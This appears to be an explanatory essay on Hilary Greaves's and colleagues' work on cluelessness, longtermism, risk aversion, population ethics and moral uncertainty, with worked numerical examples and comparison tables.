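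Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good, impartially considered, still need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish. He assumes that almost all the difference in expected value lies in the long run. Bed nets may affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and each presumably changes the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that, on a total utilitarian view, reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Mogensen thinks our evidence is too poor to rule out that bed nets slightly increase the risk, so Make-A-Wish will have the higher expected value on some of the probability functions in a reasonable person's set.

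He then applies what he calls the maximality rule, which Greaves calls liberal, and finds both charities permissible. He reserves "liberal" for a stricter rule, on which an act must have the highest expected value on at least one function. The two rules always agree when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the bed-net donor could also give half the money and lose 1 unit to paperwork. On the earlier figures, this is worth between −46 and +54. On every function, either giving everything or giving nothing has a higher expected value, so the stricter rule forbids it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better on *all* the functions.

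That is an embarrassing result, and Mogensen acknowledges that maximality can permit acts that are not best on any function. He prefers it to the stricter rule partly because of an experiment with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both preferences, so maximality can accommodate the pattern but the stricter rule can't.

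Maximality also allows people to turn down free money. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But the expected value of each bet on its own ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, so maximality permits you to refuse each in turn.

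A more cautious rule would compare options by their lowest expected values. If you reason backwards from the second bet, you get the $5 under this rule. But the rule also forbids the bed-net donation, whose lowest expected value is −90, and it would require everyone to act as though the most pessimistic probability function were correct. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality as the right rule.

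The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the set is wide enough. If a reasonable person's *p* ran only from 0.50 to 0.52, maximality would require her to fund the nets. Mogensen admits he can't prove that the set must be wider, because philosophers have no accepted account of how evidence fixes imprecise credences. The proposal that your credence should cover every chance your evidence leaves open faces a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. You know nothing about the bias of the coin drawn, but your credence in heads should be exactly one half. Mogensen therefore relies on intuition, which he considers strong and widely shared enough to put the burden of proof on those who disagree.

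They can reply that Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and that his reasoning doesn't seem to depend on the merits of Make-A-Wish. If an argument can make almost any decent-seeming use of money permissible for an impartial altruist, that is some reason to suspect one of its premises.

### Should donors look for clearer long-run effects?

In her 2020 talk, Greaves compares five responses to cluelessness, including the bold guessing described above. Another is to make the analysis more sophisticated. By 2020, GiveWell's model of bed nets included stillbirths, non-fatal illness, the loss of immunity to malaria and the spread of insecticide resistance among mosquitoes. Greaves applauds this but thinks it only slightly moves the boundary between what we know and what we don't, because the model still leaves out the effects on the size of all later populations.

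A third response is to give up on effective altruism. Greaves takes this seriously because she used to be in a similar position. She gave only £10 or £20 a month until a student told her about GiveWell, which made her confident enough to consider giving something like 10% of her salary. If cluelessness takes away that confidence, donors might reasonably ask why they aren't paying off their mortgages instead. Greaves hopes that giving up is the wrong response but doesn't argue against it in the talk.

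The fourth response is to ignore whatever we can't estimate. Greaves understands its appeal but compares it to searching under the lamppost because that is where the light is. A newer proposal, bracketing, tries to give this response a principled basis. The donor sets aside the effects she is clueless about and acts on the rest. In the bed net example, she would set aside the ±1,000 and give because of the 10.

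The proposal assumes that ignorance about some effects doesn't weaken the reasons that other effects provide. It also needs a rule for grouping effects. Suppose a donor has no idea whether the nets' effects on population or on politics will be good or bad, but knows that together they come to −20. If she sets each aside separately, she will give, because the remaining effects are worth +10, but if she considers the two together, the total is −10 and she won't. A defender can tell her to count the largest group of effects she can assess, but there may be several such groups, and they may support different acts.

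Greaves's favourite response is to "go longtermist". If bed nets matter mainly because of their effects on the far future, and we can't tell whether those effects are good, we should look for acts whose long-run effects are clearer. Her examples are reducing the risk of extinction and improving long-lasting political institutions. Although people usually raise cluelessness as an objection to longtermism, she tentatively thinks it is a reason in favour. She also discussed this in a second podcast interview, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

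Greaves and MacAskill make the fuller argument in "The Case for Strong Longtermism". Their central claim is that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They assume that the future could be enormous and that some actions available now would improve its expected value, even if only by making a disaster slightly less likely.

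In 2018 Greaves told Wiblin that she wanted to know how many departures from standard utilitarian assumptions it would take before the long term stopped dominating. The paper argues that the long term still dominates after quite a few of them. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still try to improve the lives of whoever will exist anyway. Someone who believes in rights, or in a person's freedom to favour her own projects, may still accept a duty to help when the stakes are vast and the sacrifice is modest. The argument for this duty is less secure than the claim about value, because some moral views limit what we owe to strangers however much is at stake.

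The strongest objection is that the effects of Greaves's favourite causes may be no clearer than those of bed nets. One reader of her talk could not distinguish many longtermist projects from PlayPumps, roundabouts meant to pump water for African villages as children played on them, which turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People discovered that failure because they could check the water supply, but nobody can check a project's effect on the next thousand years. Mogensen likewise thinks we lack good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk work. If a reasonable set of credences includes some functions on which such an effort backfires, maximality permits a donor to decline to fund it.

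Greaves needs to claim only that we have *more* of a clue about extinction risk than about the distant effects of bed nets. This is plausible for projects such as stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic, where it is easier to see how the equipment would help than how it would make extinction more likely. But maximality requires every function in the set to agree, so having more of a clue is not enough.

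### Two kinds of risk aversion

Some donors accept that work on extinction risk may have the higher expected value but stay with bed nets because they are unwilling to gamble on a contribution that will almost certainly change nothing. Greaves told Wiblin that whether this makes sense depends on what they don't want to risk.

Suppose the world is worth 100 units if humanity survives and 0 if it soon dies out, and the chance that it dies out is 10%. You can either cut that chance to 9% or do 1 unit of good whether or not humanity survives. Either choice adds 1 unit of expected value.

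| | Reduce extinction risk | Do certain good now |
|---|---|---|
| Difference you make | 100 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 | 1 for certain |
| Value of the world | 100 with a 91% chance, otherwise 0 | 101 with a 90% chance, otherwise 1 |

Someone who dislikes risk in the difference they make will choose the certain good, while someone who dislikes risk in how well the world goes will care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Suppose the second person counts every unit of value above 50 at half weight, so that a world worth 100 scores 75. Reducing extinction risk then has an expected score of 68.25, compared with 68.05 for the certain good, so this person should work on extinction risk.

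Greaves told Wiblin that the argument requires only that extinction is the worse outcome. That is not enough when the alternative also helps people in the worlds where humanity dies out. If you score each world by the square root of its value, the certain good scores higher, 9.14 to 9.10, because one extra unit in the worst world now counts for a great deal. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this kind of risk aversion "can go either way" on catastrophic risks.

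Wiblin objected that the supposedly certain good isn't certain. Bed nets also have huge and unpredictable long-run effects, so the difference in riskiness between the two choices may be tiny by comparison. Greaves agreed, and said that simple models treat the impact of global poverty work as known when it isn't. On the earlier bed-net figures, a donation could make the world about 1,000 units better or worse, which is a much bigger gamble than the one in the table. A donor who wants to be sure of doing good would have to believe that the long-run effects cancel out, which Greaves has already rejected.

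The 2022 paper, published in a journal in 2024, argues that aversion to risk in the difference one makes also conflicts with benevolence, the desire for the world to go better. One of its examples uses a fair coin and a small bonus, which the figures below set at 2 units.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Your difference if heads | Your difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
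| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of a value of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 22. Anyone who cares only about how the world goes should choose B. But with A you make a difference of 10 for certain, whereas with B you might make none. Someone sufficiently averse to that risk will choose A, even though B stochastically dominates it, giving at least as good a chance of reaching any level of value.

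The conflict can get worse when several people act on the same preference. In another of the paper's examples, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, say a tenth of a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and whenever one donor's risky project fails, the other's succeeds. Two safe projects therefore have a total benefit of 3.8 lives, while two risky ones are certain to save four. But each donor wants to be sure of having made a difference, so both choose the safe project and together do less good than they could have.

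Greaves and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acts whose probabilities are unclear, can lead to the same collective failure when people apply it to their own impact. Maximising the expected difference you make avoids these failures, because the act that does the most good in expectation also leads to the best world in expectation.

A donor could reply that she never claimed to be purely benevolent. She may want her own life to have mattered, and almost certainly having changed nothing would be a real loss to her. The paper allows for this, since it does not claim that such preferences are always immoral, only that people who have them are not acting purely out of concern for the world. That claim still applies to many of the donors Wiblin describes, because they cite risk aversion as a reason to think bed nets are the better way to do good.

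## Does the case for the long term depend on population ethics?

If everyone alive died tomorrow, about eight billion lives would end early, and many more would never begin. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord suppose, for illustration, that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion births a century. That makes 70 trillion future people, or nearly 9,000 for each person who would die.

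Greaves told Wiblin that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on how you think about the people who would never be born if it happened. If a good life that never begins is as great a loss as a good life cut short, preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly. The case for giving it priority is much weaker if nobody loses anything by never being born, because extinction would then be bad mainly for the eight billion people alive now.

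### Discounting and sacrifice

Discounting future welfare would make the long term less important on any view of population ethics. Greaves would discount future goods but not future welfare, and in Wiblin and Harris she reports that the more foundationally minded economists broadly agree. But she thinks one objection deserves more discussion than it usually gets. If welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and money invested now can benefit many later generations, then each generation should apparently give almost everything it has to its successors.

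Greaves replies that we should separate which outcome is better from what a decent but not perfectly impartial person may choose. She would rank outcomes without discounting welfare and separately limit how much morality can require of anyone. An example she uses elsewhere in the interview supports this. Suppose there are two ways to bury toxic waste, and one will condemn everyone alive in a thousand years to lives of pain. If the safe method costs no more, choosing it requires no sacrifice, yet a discount on welfare would still weaken the reason to choose it.

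Wiblin doubts that there is such a limit, because it would be suspicious if the true morality demanded only what we find comfortable. Greaves sympathizes but thinks economists have a fair reply. If morality demands more than anyone will do, governments will need a less demanding standard for practical purposes, and people will argue about that standard instead. She does not say how demanding that standard should be, so her answer defends the claim about which future is best but not any particular claim about how much we should give up for it.

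### Total, average and critical-level theories

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they contain different numbers of people. Greaves surveys the main candidates in *Population axiology* (2017) and finds a serious objection to each.

According to total utilitarianism, the outcome with the greater sum of welfare is better, where a life at zero is on the border of being worth living. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives, each at 100, for a total of 10¹². A world where everyone is at 0.00001 has a higher total if it contains more than 10¹⁷ people, so total utilitarianism implies that it is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this problem famous in 1984, called it the repugnant conclusion.

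Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, because average welfare in the second world is 0.00001 however many people live there. But suppose 1,000 people already exist, each with a welfare of 100, and compare two possible additions to that population.

| Theory | No addition | Add 1,000 people at +10 | Add 10 people at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 110,000 | 99,000 |
| Average | 100 | 55 | 98 |
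| Critical level of 20 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 78,800 |

The people at +10 are glad to be alive, and the people at −100 would rather never have been born. On the average view, it is still better to add the miserable people, a result known as the sadistic conclusion. In Wiblin's even simpler case, everyone is at −100, and adding people at −90 counts as an improvement because it raises the average. He also points out that, on this view, the value of having a child would depend on how many aliens there are and how well their lives are going.

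Critical-level theories modify total utilitarianism so that each life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount, here 20. A world of people at 0.00001 is then worse than an empty one. But the table shows that these theories also imply the sadistic conclusion, and a large enough population at 20.00001 is still better than any number of excellent lives. Raising the critical level makes the lives just above it more attractive, but it also widens the range of lives that are worth living yet make the world worse.

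### Is it good to make happy people?

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views develop this thought. They hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so adding happy people is not in itself an improvement.

"Neutral" is hard to define precisely. Suppose that adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as it was. We could start with world A and add one person at a wellbeing level of 100 to get B1, or add the same person at 50 to get B2, with no effect on anyone else. B1 and B2 would each be exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But B1 is better for the added person and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is better than B2.

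One way to resist the case for the long term is to deny that we can compare populations of different sizes. But then a trillion people in bliss would be no better than a trillion and one people in torment. Another is to count only people who are alive now, which Greaves describes as the most extreme form of discounting possible. On that view, how we bury toxic waste doesn't matter if it could harm only people who aren't born yet.

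A more careful version counts only the people who will exist whatever you choose. This runs into the non-identity problem, because almost any decision changes who is later conceived, as in the example of the old lady crossing the road. The people who would suffer from the leaking waste in a thousand years would mostly not have existed if you had buried it safely, so on this version their suffering hardly counts against the leak. Wiblin asks whether the theory would look better in a world where people's identities were less fragile. Greaves sees little comfort in a theory that works only in worlds unlike ours.

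The same problem affects the suggestion that someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still work to improve the lives of whoever will exist anyway. Our choices affect who will be alive in a thousand years, so almost none of those people will exist whatever we do. To make sense of improving their lives, we need a way to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

Christopher Meacham, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, offers a harm-minimizing theory. On theories of this kind, the best outcome is the one with the least harm, where a person's harm is the gap between the welfare she has and the most she could have had. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose welfare would be 50, or wait and have a different child, whose welfare would be 100. On a simple version of the theory, having the first child involves no harm, because she could not have had more than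 50. Meacham instead matches people in one outcome with counterparts in the other. The first child's counterpart is the second child, so having the first involves a harm of 50, and the couple should wait. Having no child at all involves no harm, so the theory preserves Narveson's neutrality.

Greaves told Wiblin that this was the best theory she had seen in the person-affecting spirit, though as she recalled, Meacham was not convinced by it. In her survey, she points out a problem for theories of this kind. Suppose the options are having no child, having a child with wellbeing of 90, and having the same child with wellbeing of 100. The life at 90 then involves a harm of 10 and ranks below having no child, but if the option of 100 were unavailable, the two would tie. By the same reasoning, a future full of superb lives would rank below extinction if some available policy could have made those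 lives slightly better.

Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. This asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be an improvement, because the future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones do not offset them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on a paper in which he denies that the asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. If neutrality means that happy lives have a value of exactly zero, the conclusion that extinction would be better looks hard to avoid. If it means that worlds with and without those lives are incomparable, it does not follow that extinction would be better or that it would be worse.

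### Why Greaves accepts the repugnant conclusion

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory free of such problems. Philosophers have since proved a series of impossibility theorems. Each starts with several conditions that seem compelling, such as avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, and shows that no theory can satisfy them all.

A theory that Theodore Sider constructed as an illustration, but did not endorse, shows how avoiding some problems creates others. It avoids both of those conclusions by giving people with positive welfare less weight the lower they rank. With a weighting factor of 1.1, a world with one person at 100 and another at 20 scores 100 + 20/1.1, or about 118.2. If both were at 61, total welfare would be higher and equally shared, but the score would fall to about 116.5. The theory therefore ranks the unequal world higher, though hardly anyone thinks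 inequality is good in itself.

Thomas (2018) argues that some of the impossibility theorems rely on a condition that does not properly reflect egalitarian intuitions, and that others assume a view of the structure of welfare that we cannot take for granted. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021) extends the impossibility results to prospects, which are gambles over possible populations. Since every real decision about population involves risk, this extension makes it harder to escape the results by questioning the structure of welfare.

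Accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way to avoid the impossibility theorems in population ethics. Every theorem Greaves surveyed assumes that we must avoid that conclusion or a close relative, and total utilitarianism satisfies all the other conditions. This is a large part of why she favours total utilitarianism. She told Wiblin that the repugnant conclusion is "not actually that bad" once you have seen the alternatives, though she thinks reasonable people can disagree.

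She also doubts the intuition against it. Lives barely worth living are supposed to be good for the people who live them, but most of us find the description depressing. Wiblin adds that we can imagine being one very happy person but not being a million slightly happy ones.

Greaves distinguishes three kinds of life that might be barely worth living. One is long and drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes", in Parfit's phrase. Another is very good but lasts only a second. The third combines wonderful experiences with torture, and the good just outweighs the bad. How repugnant the conclusion seems may depend on which kind you have in mind. But total utilitarianism implies the conclusion for all three, so its defenders cannot rely on only the most attractive kind. Wiblin remarks that the torture in the third also raises the worry that some suffering may be very hard to outweigh, and Greaves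 calls this a fair comment.

That worry leads to a better reason for rejecting total utilitarianism. The first world again has 10 billion people at 100. The second has 10 billion people in torment at −100 plus a vast number at 0.00001, and its total is higher if the vast group has more than 2 × 10¹⁷ people. Total utilitarianism then ranks the second world as better, which is sometimes called the very repugnant conclusion. Our difficulty in imagining slightly happy lives does not explain why this seems so bad. Someone who accepts the original repugnant conclusion also can't assume that the remaining conditions will all be easy to satisfy or give up. Arrhenius (2011) proved a theorem that replaces the condition of avoiding the repugnant conclusion with a logically weaker one, which he considers more convincing.

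In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists, including Greaves, published a joint statement, "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?". They agreed that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. This is much weaker than saying the conclusion is true, and people who reject total utilitarianism for other reasons can accept it.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

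Someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably false may still have some credence in it. They then face the practical problem of moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is correct.

Greaves says that if A and B are equally good on one theory and A is much better on another, you should choose A. Sometimes the theories agree. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) questions whether unresolved disputes about population leave us as ignorant about climate policy as they seem to. Wiblin suggests that work on the long term might also be easy to justify, because it is good on some theories and harmless on others. Greaves replies that resources are limited, so we need to know whether this work is better than, say, reducing global poverty.

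The standard approach to harder cases is to maximise expected moral value, using your credences in the theories as the probabilities. This requires a common unit for the theories' values. Suppose A contains 4 people at 50 and B contains 16 people at 25. B's total is 200 higher, but its average is 25 lower. If you have a credence of one half in each theory, B's expected value seems to be higher by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But you could multiply every value on the average theory by a million without changing any of its rankings, and A's expected value would then be much higher than B's.

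One solution is to set a common unit using something the theories agree on. For example, total utilitarians and people who count only the present generation can agree on the value of curing someone alive today. Another solution is to scale the theories so that their values are equally spread out across the options. Some philosophers think that values can't be meaningfully compared across theories at all.

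Greaves and Ord show that, when the population at stake is large enough, maximising expected moral value usually favours the option that total utilitarianism recommends, however low your credence in it. This is because, as the future population grows, the amount at stake grows without limit under total utilitarianism but not under most rival theories.

They apply this to extinction using the population figures at the start of this section. Suppose everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The future contains 10,000 times as many people as the present generation, so on the total view the expected gain is 10,000/100,000, or 10%, of one generation's welfare. Subtracting the 0.1% sacrifice leaves a net gain of 9.9%. If only present people count, and we ignore the small reduction in their own risk of death, the sacrifice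 is a loss of 0.1%. The net gain on the total view is 99 times as large as this loss, so making the sacrifice has the higher expected moral value if your credence in the total view is more than about 1% of your credence in the person-affecting one.

This calculation sets the unit by the value of benefits to living people. Greaves and Ord find that if you equalise the spread of values instead, the result depends on details such as which options you include. Credence in critical-level theories also matters. A 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 20 together have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of 4. If future lives had welfare below that level, a larger population would count against preventing extinction.

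The asymmetry presents another difficulty, at least if adding a happy life has a value of exactly zero. Suppose 1% of future lives are as bad as the others are good. On the total view the future is still well worth having, but on the asymmetry each additional generation makes things worse. The stakes on the asymmetry are only about a hundredth as large, but they grow at the same rate, so a bigger population does not make your credence in it irrelevant. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory would escape being outweighed as the population grows. The asymmetry seems to, although in this example the total view still outweighs it unless your credence in the asymmetry is about a hundred times your credence in the total view.

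Greaves and Ord discuss whether their result is a reason to reject expected moral value altogether, since it would be absurd for a minuscule credence that burning cats is wonderful to determine what you do. They reply that nobody who has followed the debate should have less than about 1% credence in total and critical-level views, so preventing extinction is more like insuring a house against fire. They still accept that rejecting the method would not be unreasonable. That seems right, since someone who is 95% confident that extinction deprives nobody of anything might reasonably object to acting as though it did.

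### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom and others proposed the parliamentary model, which might let theories in which you have less credence influence your decision without dominating it. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you do whatever the delegates would agree on after bargaining and voting. Greaves told Wiblin that people hoped the model would avoid comparing units between theories, accommodate theories that do not assign numerical values, and allow compromise.

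She tried to make it precise using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool from economics. You begin with a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining fails. For each option, you calculate its gain over this point according to each theory, raise each gain to the power of your credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The best option has the highest product. Changing a theory's unit of value multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

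When Wiblin asked in 2018 whether this worked better than the standard approach, Greaves said no. One problem is that a theory on which nothing is at stake can block an improvement. Its gain is zero for every option, so every product is zero, however much is at stake on the other theories. That is awkward for a donor who gives some credence to a view on which extinction and survival are equally good.

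In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found other problems. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to preventing extinction or to helping homeless people. She has a credence of one half in each of two theories.

| | Value on total utilitarianism | Value on common-sense morality |
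|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, with a disagreement point of −10 on each theory, bargaining results in the sensible compromise of letting two die and preventing extinction. If she considers them separately, bargaining results in a coin toss for each, including for whether to kill someone. The answer therefore depends on how she divides up her decisions, which is a serious defect because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once.

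The method initially seems better at explaining why people divide their donations. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours reducing poverty and 0.4 in one that favours helping animals could give £600 of a £1,000 donation to poverty and £400 to animals. But the method rates this split no higher than a lottery that gives the whole £1,000 to poverty with a 60% chance and to animals otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept this.

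In their 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively preferred at least one version of maximising expected moral value, though they admitted that the case was not clear-cut. They still gave that verdict in the abstract of the institute's working paper of the same title (2023), although they thought bargaining somewhat less prone to letting a very unlikely theory dictate decisions. The version published that year in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* was more favourable to bargaining than Greaves had been in 2018. In it, they concluded that bargaining did many of the things people had hoped for, but that maximising expected moral value did too if you compared theories by the spread of their values. They left open which approach was better.

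Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have since developed another bargaining method to support splitting donations in proportion to credence. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The choice of method could greatly affect how much money goes to preventing extinction. A donor with a 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in a person-affecting view might give about a tenth of her money to this work under a proportional rule, but all her money if she maximised expected moral value using Greaves and Ord's figures.
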